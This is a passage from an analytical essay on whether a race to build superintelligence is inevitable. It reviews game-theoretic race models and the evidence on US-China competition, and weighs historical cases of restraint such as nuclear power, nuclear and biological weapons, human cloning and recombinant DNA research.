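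Part of the problem remains even when there are few developers and all of them mean well. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several developers honestly estimate the danger and any of them can go ahead alone. The least cautious developer then decides for everybody, and it is probably the one that has underestimated the danger most.

### Cutting corners to win

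Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early and influential model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each developer has a capability c, which measures how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each developer also chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s. The developer with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

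Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, both of them know this, and losing is worth nothing to either. The rival can drop all its precautions and still score 0.5. To stay ahead, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3, so it wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If its lead were 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 90%. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on how the model measures safety, but they show why a close race is dangerous.

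The danger falls if losing is less bad. Suppose coming second to a safe winner is worth half as much as winning. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can now raise its safety to 0.6, because up to that point the rival does better by accepting second place than by lowering its own safety enough to overtake.

More competitors raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and losing is worth nothing, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two developers and 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises when developers know more about each other's progress, because a developer that knows it is slightly behind can tell exactly how much safety it must sacrifice to take the lead.

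Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead over China so that it could give up part of that lead to improve safety when it mattered. The model supports this argument for racing, because in it a bigger lead results in more safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China lets the United States pull ahead without attacking and the US government actually gives up some of its lead for safety, and they doubt both. Trying to build a lead may also make the rival speed up, which the model leaves out because it fixes each developer's capability at the start.

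The model's treatment of disaster is a bigger limitation. When losing is worth nothing, a disaster is no worse than defeat, so fear of disaster gives developers no reason to quit the race. The model includes no one who would rather lose to a rival than see humanity die out.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present a model in which catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. The model has several parts, so an invented example comes first. It is simpler than the model and differs from it.

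Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe strikes, a state that races alone wins, and if both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

If both states pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, and the state that pauses can expect −0.15C. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, so each can expect 0.36 − 0.28C. The table gives one state's expected payoff for three values of C.

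| | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| It pauses, rival races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.08, when they could have had 0.50 if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma lasts as long as C is below about 2.3. When C is above about 2.8, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

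Between those values, the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will race. At a C of 2.5, a state should pause if it is at least 63% confident that its rival will pause too. At 2.8, 6% confidence is enough. In this range, reassurance can stop a race even if neither state's preferences change.

C is how much worse catastrophe is than losing, divided by how much worse losing is than winning. An official who thinks defeat by a dictatorship would be about as bad as extinction has a C near 0 and will want to race. One who thinks the loser would remain a prosperous, independent country, and that extinction would be far worse, has a C far above 2.8. People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad it would be to lose to the enemy.

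States may also misjudge the risk. If both think each racer adds 5% instead of 15%, racing is better for each, whatever the other does, as long as C is below 9. Suppose C is 5 and each racer actually adds 15%, but only one state knows the true risk. That state pauses, the other races, and both face a 15% chance of catastrophe. Self-interest restrains a state only if it believes in the danger, which seriously weakens any argument that rational states will stop by themselves.

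*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that rivals may race however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose the example is changed slightly, so that the risk is 15% as soon as anyone races and a second racer adds nothing to it. A state whose rival is already racing then faces the same risk whether or not it races, so it may as well race for a chance of winning, however large C is. But a state whose rival has paused would create the whole risk by racing, so it does better to pause if C is above 2.3. Either mutual restraint or a mutual race can therefore last, and which one does depends heavily on what the rivals first come to expect of each other.

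### Roussel's four worlds

Roussel and colleagues also consider two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and describe their situation with four variables.

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the winner is than the loser. It runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
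- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a loss of control would be for both states, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far a lead in capability settles who wins.

A state that pauses takes no risk. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues assumed this number, drawing on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

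1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With no gap between the two states, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one leads by a gap (Δ) of 0.2 and σ is 0.1, its chance is 88%. Racing while the other state pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's own position, so if two equal states have a σ of 0.1 and only one races, it has an 82% chance of winning.

The model has four possible outcomes. In "harmony", both states pause. In "preemption", both race, even if they see that the race may end in ruin. In "trust", they face a trust dilemma, in which both could pause or both could race. In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to get ahead.

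Their formulas give the following ranges of C for each outcome when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Two equal states will each pause regardless of what the other does only if C reaches 8.9, which is very high. The threshold is high because a second racer adds no risk in this model, where only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Pausing while a rival races reduces the risk only from 15% to about 12%, because the careless state usually wins. The threshold would be lower if losing states kept building after the race, or if two hurried projects were more dangerous than one. Roussel and colleagues list the assumption that the race ends with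 the first success as one of the model's limitations.

The hardest problem in the table is the laggard's temptation to race. At a lead of 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause, but 38% if it races alone. The frontrunner can't remove this temptation by pausing, because its restraint is what gives the laggard a chance. It could make losing more bearable, for instance by promising to share the benefits. If that lowered W from 1 to 0.7, the laggard would start to pause at a C of 2.2 instead of 3.6, but the laggard might not believe the promise.

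More uncertainty also favours restraint, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. If σ doubles to 0.2, two equal states pause unconditionally at a C of 2.2 instead of 8.9. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but this doesn't quite match their formula, in which the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%. Somebody therefore always builds superintelligence in this model, even in harmony, where both states wait until it is safe. The model is a good answer to people who say self-interest forces states to race, but it leaves open whether states would ever give up superintelligence for good.

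It also treats each state as one person with steady preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since American presidents face an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about a distant catastrophe. They expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Whether winning is worth it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a state that races has to get past three dangers.

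The first danger is war. A weapon that could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent threatens that rival's existence, so the rival has good reason to attack before the weapon is ready. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but advocates of racing assume that it does. The racing state could try to work in secret, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win the race itself, but then the racing state couldn't count on winning.

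A state that built a superintelligence could also lose control of it, since a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat its builder's too. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and that control is most likely to fail during such rapid growth. Finally, whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold enormous power at home, so a democratic state that raced to protect democracy from foreign dictators might lose its own to the people running the project.

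A state has to survive all three dangers, so its chances of surviving each one multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has an 80% chance of surviving each danger and a 50% chance of beating its rival. Its chance of winning and enjoying the result is 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma, and that they could escape it if each could verify that the other was holding back.

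This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both beliefs, but governments may hold neither. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over something that looks harmless, and expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also removes much of the reason to race. The most worrying government would be one that believed in the military advantage and ignored the danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion doesn't apply to such a government, because it isn't well informed.

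Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a lead in AI would bring a decisive military advantage. Advocates of racing tend to imagine a particular level of AI that lets its owner dominate everyone below that level. But if AI improves in many small steps, being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate. A state might need to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. Rivals could prevent such a gap by training their own models on the leading model's answers to copy its behaviour, or by stealing the model, since AI companies' security probably cannot stop a determined state. They could also sabotage the leader's data centers. Even a state with a large lead in AI would still have to build the weapons.

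An intelligence explosion could give one state a very large lead before its rivals reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that had lost control of its AI could not use its lead. This makes racing look like a worse gamble, though a decisive victory remains possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum update a table of payoffs as their argument proceeds, and say that only the order of the numbers matters. In the first table, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the risks of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. In the third, doubts about decisive victory lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the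 dominant strategy.

Strictly speaking, this isn't enough, because in the third table a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains 1 by racing if its rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. Mutual restraint has to be at least slightly better for a state than racing alone. It may well be, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect cooperation to bring other benefits, such as shared safety research, and a state that races alone still risks losing control. If the payoffs include both, the situation becomes a trust dilemma.

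### Rivals that can respond

Real developers can slow down, see what happens and speed up again, rather than making a single choice and waiting for the result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two profit-seeking firms that can do this. Safety research advances at a steady pace g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. While the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits.

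Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the risk of disaster per year. In the simplest version, where λ is constant, there are two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Pacing means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. Below the lower cutoff, two firms that are level with safety research cannot sustain pacing together. Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last, but a firm whose rival always races would no longer want to do the same.

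For example, suppose that α is 30% a year, β is 20% and safety research moves at half of top speed. The cutoffs are then risks of 5% and 15% a year. If safety research moved at nine tenths of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 3%, because a firm would gain little by racing instead of keeping pace with safety research. Faster safety research therefore makes the technology safer and also makes rivals more willing to slow down.

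The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they gave any weight to the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Pacing also requires the leading firm to wait while its rival catches up, so if safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. There, the need to wait could prevent pacing altogether, because an American government might refuse any slowdown that let China catch up.

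Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its best models for six months, it can race for that long before its rival finds out. If the rival is moving at half of top speed to do safety research, the racing firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. A firm can therefore benefit from letting outsiders inspect its unreleased models, provided its rival does the same.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model of when firms would stop, in which stopping is permanent. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point even though both are selfish, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm is too worried that the other is irrational and will never stop, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster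 is certain.

Better monitoring can make firms less likely to stop when they have only moderate trust in each other. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this, because a firm can then stop first and expect its rival to respond quickly.

These results differ from those of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, developers choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. When rivals can respond, they can also use it to reward each other's restraint. Two heads of frontier developers, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, seem to see themselves in the second situation. Fudenberg and Koh quote both saying in January 2026 that they would favour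 a slowdown if their competitors joined in.

### Are the United States and China racing?

A government could order all its companies to slow down. In the United States, the usual objection is that China would then win. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, disputes that there is such a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears falling behind. Their claims could still be true, but this interest is a reason to check them carefully.

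The public evidence mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also found nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to download. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

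The main evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. After a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues cite this as a typical argument against a moratorium. Wu's announcement shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. But $53 billion is about 7% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026 alone, and a company's plan doesn't prove that there is a national one. A secret government program is possible, though it would need huge data centers and a huge number of chips.

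American and Chinese companies certainly compete to sell AI, and that competition could produce superintelligence even if no government aims for it. The inevitability argument therefore doesn't require a race between states, except to support the claim that a US government could achieve nothing by restraining its own companies. If China is mainly following the American frontier, a US slowdown would leave it with less to copy and might slow both countries for a while.

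China could also start racing because it believes that the United States already is. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. In a trust dilemma, China's belief that the United States is racing would be enough to start a race that neither government wanted.

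## Whether history shows that valuable technologies get built anyway

People have delayed several valuable technologies, confined some to a few countries and given up others. This record counts against the argument, often made by people who think rivals will keep racing until someone has superintelligence, that humanity has never turned down a technology this useful. But hardly any of these technologies offered advantages as large as those of superintelligence.

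### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a careful version of technological determinism called the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop. Funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough.

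Suppose that superintelligence would cost $100 billion to build today, and that general progress halves the cost every two years. After 20 years it would cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A ban that covered only AI development would therefore get harder to enforce over time. The cost might fall more slowly under a ban, though, since much of the saving comes from AI research.

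Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, so it does not imply that superintelligence will be built within any particular number of years. A halt lasting two centuries would be consistent with it. Bostrom also says the conjecture could be false, either because some possible technology is too hard to develop however long people try, or because people never develop one that they could have. The inevitability argument has to rule out the second possibility, and Bostrom does not claim to have done so.

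### Dafoe on competition

Scholars who study single inventions closely find people arguing and changing their minds, and tend to conclude that technology has no course of its own, while those who study centuries at a time find steady trends that nobody chose. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2015 that both groups can be right, because people choose freely in the short run, but military and economic competition limits which choices last.

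In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Dafoe accepted the saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology, but if a rival adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the society must eventually copy the rival or lose resources to it.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the 1600s the Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmaking under central control and, he says, paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Japan then fell far behind in firearms for about two centuries, although farmers kept muskets to scare off animals. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated their cannons. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

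Japan's restraint lasted only as long as stronger powers left it alone. This is good evidence that one country cannot refuse a decisive technology forever while others develop it. It is much weaker evidence that a refusal by every capable country would fail, because no country would then have the technology to threaten the others. Dafoe's theory predicts that restraint by one country will eventually fail, but the theory depends on competition, which a moratorium covering all the major powers would remove for as long as they kept to it.

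### Mechanize's argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a much bolder determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley and argue that people's barriers can only delay it. Their conclusion is about AI that can do every human job, but the same reasoning would apply to superintelligence.

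The case for inevitability begins with inventions that people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in 1937. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, is a recent example of how quickly invention follows opportunity. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train it first became available around 2020.

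Independent invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, the world would still have had telephones in the 1870s. But nobody was trying to prevent telephones. The inventors in each pair also knew much the same science and hoped for similar rewards, and a law can remove a reward for everybody at once. Independent invention therefore supports the inevitability argument's premise that there are several rivals, but does little to support its premise that no one can stop them all.

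Inventions can also come very late. In Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes mapping the connections between more than 1,550 technologies and being surprised by how late the hourglass appeared. Blown glass is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is a painting from 1338. Such long gaps are probably less common now, because far more people are trying to invent things.

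Barnett and colleagues also infer from similarities between isolated civilizations that a problem often has only one efficient solution. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, but both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and professional armies.

Luke Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs used wheels on children's toys but not for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago rejects this because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas loaded goods onto llamas that could have pulled carts.

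Whatever the reason, the Aztecs are a poor example of a law that societies with the same problems reach the same solutions, but they fit Dafoe's mechanism better. The Spanish had conquered them by 1521 and brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so the technology spread through conquest even though wheels were not why the Spanish won.

### Nuclear weapons as the test

The most important claim in Mechanize's essay is that a technology is easier to hold back when it has substitutes. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation has held back nuclear power, but think this was easy because coal, gas and dams can also produce electricity. They consider nuclear weapons the true test because conventional weapons are nowhere near as powerful, and say many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit their spread. They also mention Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery,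 which smugglers defeated, and American restrictions on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

Nuclear weapons are a fair test of whether states that have a weapon with no substitute will give it up, but they show little about whether governments can prevent one from being built, because no government able to stop the Manhattan Project tried to. The United States started the project largely because it feared a German bomb, and carried on after learning in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Governments first negotiated seriously about international control in 1946, after Hiroshima.

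Encryption is a better comparison for finished AI models than for the training of new ones. Anyone can copy encryption software for free and run it on a cheap computer. A finished AI model is similar once its developer publishes it or a thief leaks it, but training a new frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

Drago's best reply is that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy was once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidized it because they saw the harm from burning coal and oil, and it is now competitive on cost. A substitute for superintelligence might be narrower AI that discovers drugs or designs factories but lacks a general ability to plan and act. If this gave people most of what they wanted, they would lose much less by giving up superintelligence.

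Dafoe doubts that anyone can steer technology this way very often. To do so, someone has to spot two workable paths when the market is already searching hard for them, and then predict where each one leads. Narrower AI might also satisfy patients and shareholders but not an army that feared a rival's superintelligence. So Drago shows that the lack of a substitute today need not be permanent, but not that people can find one for every purpose.

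Drago also objects that Mechanize's theory is unfalsifiable, because a determinist can say that any technology people built offered a decisive advantage and that any they didn't build wasn't important enough. Barnett and colleagues have a partial answer, because they specify that the advantage must be quick and overwhelming. A technology that clearly met this condition but that every capable country gave up would refute the theory. But so few technologies meet it that history contains only a handful of fair tests, far too few to establish that anything is inevitable.

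The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something that would happen anyway. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Barnett and colleagues say people can hasten the outcome. But if hiring engineers brings full automation forward, persuading engineers not to work on it, or forbidding them to, should delay it.

### Three technologies people held back from

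AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, who looked for technologies that people were tempted to use but avoided or slowed down. The estimates of what people gave up come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Starting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
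| Geoengineering | Large countries, global organizations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | 1964 (US), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 |

One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Large countries hold back because nobody knows whether the risks are small. This is partly because most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund, and because environmental groups campaign against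 particular experiments.

This restraint may not last. A taboo on geoengineering among scientists broke in 2006, and the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold within two years. By July 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), people were increasingly presenting it as a possible emergency remedy. The benefits in the table are also mostly still to come, since they depend on how much damage warming does by mid-century, so countries have held back while they had much less to gain than they will then.

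Restrictions on nuclear power held back the technology as well as its use. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction was 20%, three missed doublings would leave plants almost twice as expensive as they could have been. But Italy's ban did not stop France from building dozens of reactors. Restraint in some countries would not prevent superintelligence either, because it only has to be built in one place.

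In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* estimates that this could have saved a few months for COVID-19. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a separate estimate of one to eight months, which would have saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. If each death meant ten lost years of life, that is 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, somewhat fewer than AI Impacts suggests.

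Some experts doubt that challenge trials would have helped much. Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke, who points out that COVID-19 was common enough for ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. Challenge trials typically have fewer than 100 participants, which limits what researchers can conclude from them. Scientists also never abandoned the method, and ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018. The case is mainly interesting for the incentives involved. People blame ethics boards for approving a trial that kills someone, but hardly anyone blames them when a vaccine comes late. An AI regulator in the same position would have a strong incentive to withhold approval.

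AI Impacts itself raises the main doubt about all three cases, which is how much of the value any one actor could have captured. A company that speeds up a vaccine by two months saves many lives but may not sell many more doses. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, but the plant's owner cannot charge for it. The incentive any one actor resisted might therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

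Some of it was real, because a large country could gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from geoengineering that cost no more than ten billion. But AI developers expect to sell what they make. Even if competition left them only a small share of superintelligence's value, that share could exceed anything in the table. So although the three cases are good evidence that norms and regulators can block projects worth billions to the people who want them, they are weak evidence that a project worth trillions to its builder could be blocked.

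### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone would create a dangerous new microbe. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions, and the US government issued safety rules the following year. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin produced by genetically altered bacteria.

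The delay was short, and the scientists who called for it did not want to abandon the technology. It is a good precedent for pausing while researchers work out how to proceed safely. It also shows that a field can stop tempting research at short notice when its leaders ask, although nobody had yet built an industry on this research.

The refusal to clone people has been more lasting. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries responded by banning human reproductive cloning. Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, so cloning a person is probably feasible, though the high failure rate in animals suggests it would endanger both mother and child.

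Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a counterexample to their view. They answer that even fully developed cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that one generation is too short a test. This is reasonable, since a government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait 25 years for the clone to finish a doctorate, and could get plenty of physicists sooner by funding universities. Cloning shows that nearly all scientists will leave a feasible technology alone for decades when the rewards are small and most people find it repugnant.

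The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a related norm, the one against creating gene-edited babies. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists condemned him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm could survive this violation because the twins did not endanger anyone else, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive a single violation.

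### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine of those produced today's arsenals, 71% to 76% did not lead to a lasting one. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

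Many of the states that could have built nuclear weapons but did not were protected by an ally's weapons, and the superpowers pressured others. Their restraint still counts against the idea that every state able to build a decisive weapon will do so. But it limited the spread of nuclear weapons after they had been invented. Stopping three quarters of superintelligence projects would not prevent superintelligence if one of the others succeeded.

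States have also chosen not to build some weapons. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a ten-gigaton version, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. It was easy to do without because ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city.

Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned the weapons worldwide but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and continued into the early 1990s. AI Impacts calls this the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider unethical.

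Most countries have nevertheless stayed out of biological warfare. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people, so armies had little to lose by giving them up. The ban survived nearly 20 years of Soviet cheating partly because the weapons did not give the Soviet Union control of the world. People who believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage expect that anyone who successfully cheated on a ban on it would gain that control.

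### Maas's list and the missing record

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, and says many of them need much more analysis. Some cases were unintended. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Others were deliberate, as when Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. In the early 1990s, the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

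Many of the technologies on the list may simply have been poor. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles soon made them unnecessary. Maas says early electric cars lost out because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and limited the cars' range, which would also explain why people who wanted to tour bought something else. Dafoe thinks such claims are probably overstated in general, because the path people took was often the more practical one.

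Giving up a technology because it doesn't work well is not evidence that people would forgo a valuable one. Maas accepts that this happened in some cases, and that political infighting or instability explains others. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few. Many cases also involve just one or two countries. For these reasons, far fewer than 160 cases count against inevitability.

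However, the historical record probably leaves out many decisions not to build a technology. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, writes that "the victors write the history, in technology as in war". The atomic bomb is well known, but a weapon that a committee rejected in 1955 may survive only as a memo in an archive, and people who find the memo may assume that the weapon would never have worked.

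An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people could have built 100 valuable technologies, and they built 60 and refused 40. If historians know about 90% of the ones people built and 10% of the ones they refused, they will count 54 built and four refused. The refusal rate will appear to be about 7% instead of 40%.

Nobody knows the real percentages, and this kind of bias can also favour the other side. Someone who looks for refusals will find them, and Maas's list has no matching list of equally tempting technologies that people built. We therefore can't estimate how often people resist from either Maas's list or Mechanize's examples, though the refusals on the list do refute the claim that people never resist.

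Lost technologies offer some evidence about how long a refusal to build could last. Maas's later essay *Technically Lost* describes how American engineers forgot in the late 1980s how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s. Such know-how can fade within little more than a decade after production ends. A long moratorium might similarly erode the skills needed to build frontier AI. But people eventually recovered or matched most of the important technologies the essay discusses, as Bostrom's conjecture would predict. The research papers and many of the models would also survive a moratorium.

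### Whether AI meets the conditions

Restraint has worked best when people had a substitute, regulators could see the facilities, scientists disapproved of the work, or an accident had frightened the public. AI only partly meets each of these conditions.

Existing AI is a partial substitute for superintelligence. A ban on more capable systems would leave people with AI that can already write software and prove theorems, so they would lose only the further gains. But the ban would not satisfy a government that thought superintelligence was the only defence against a rival's. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was easier because the United States kept its nuclear deterrent. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence has no comparable alternative.

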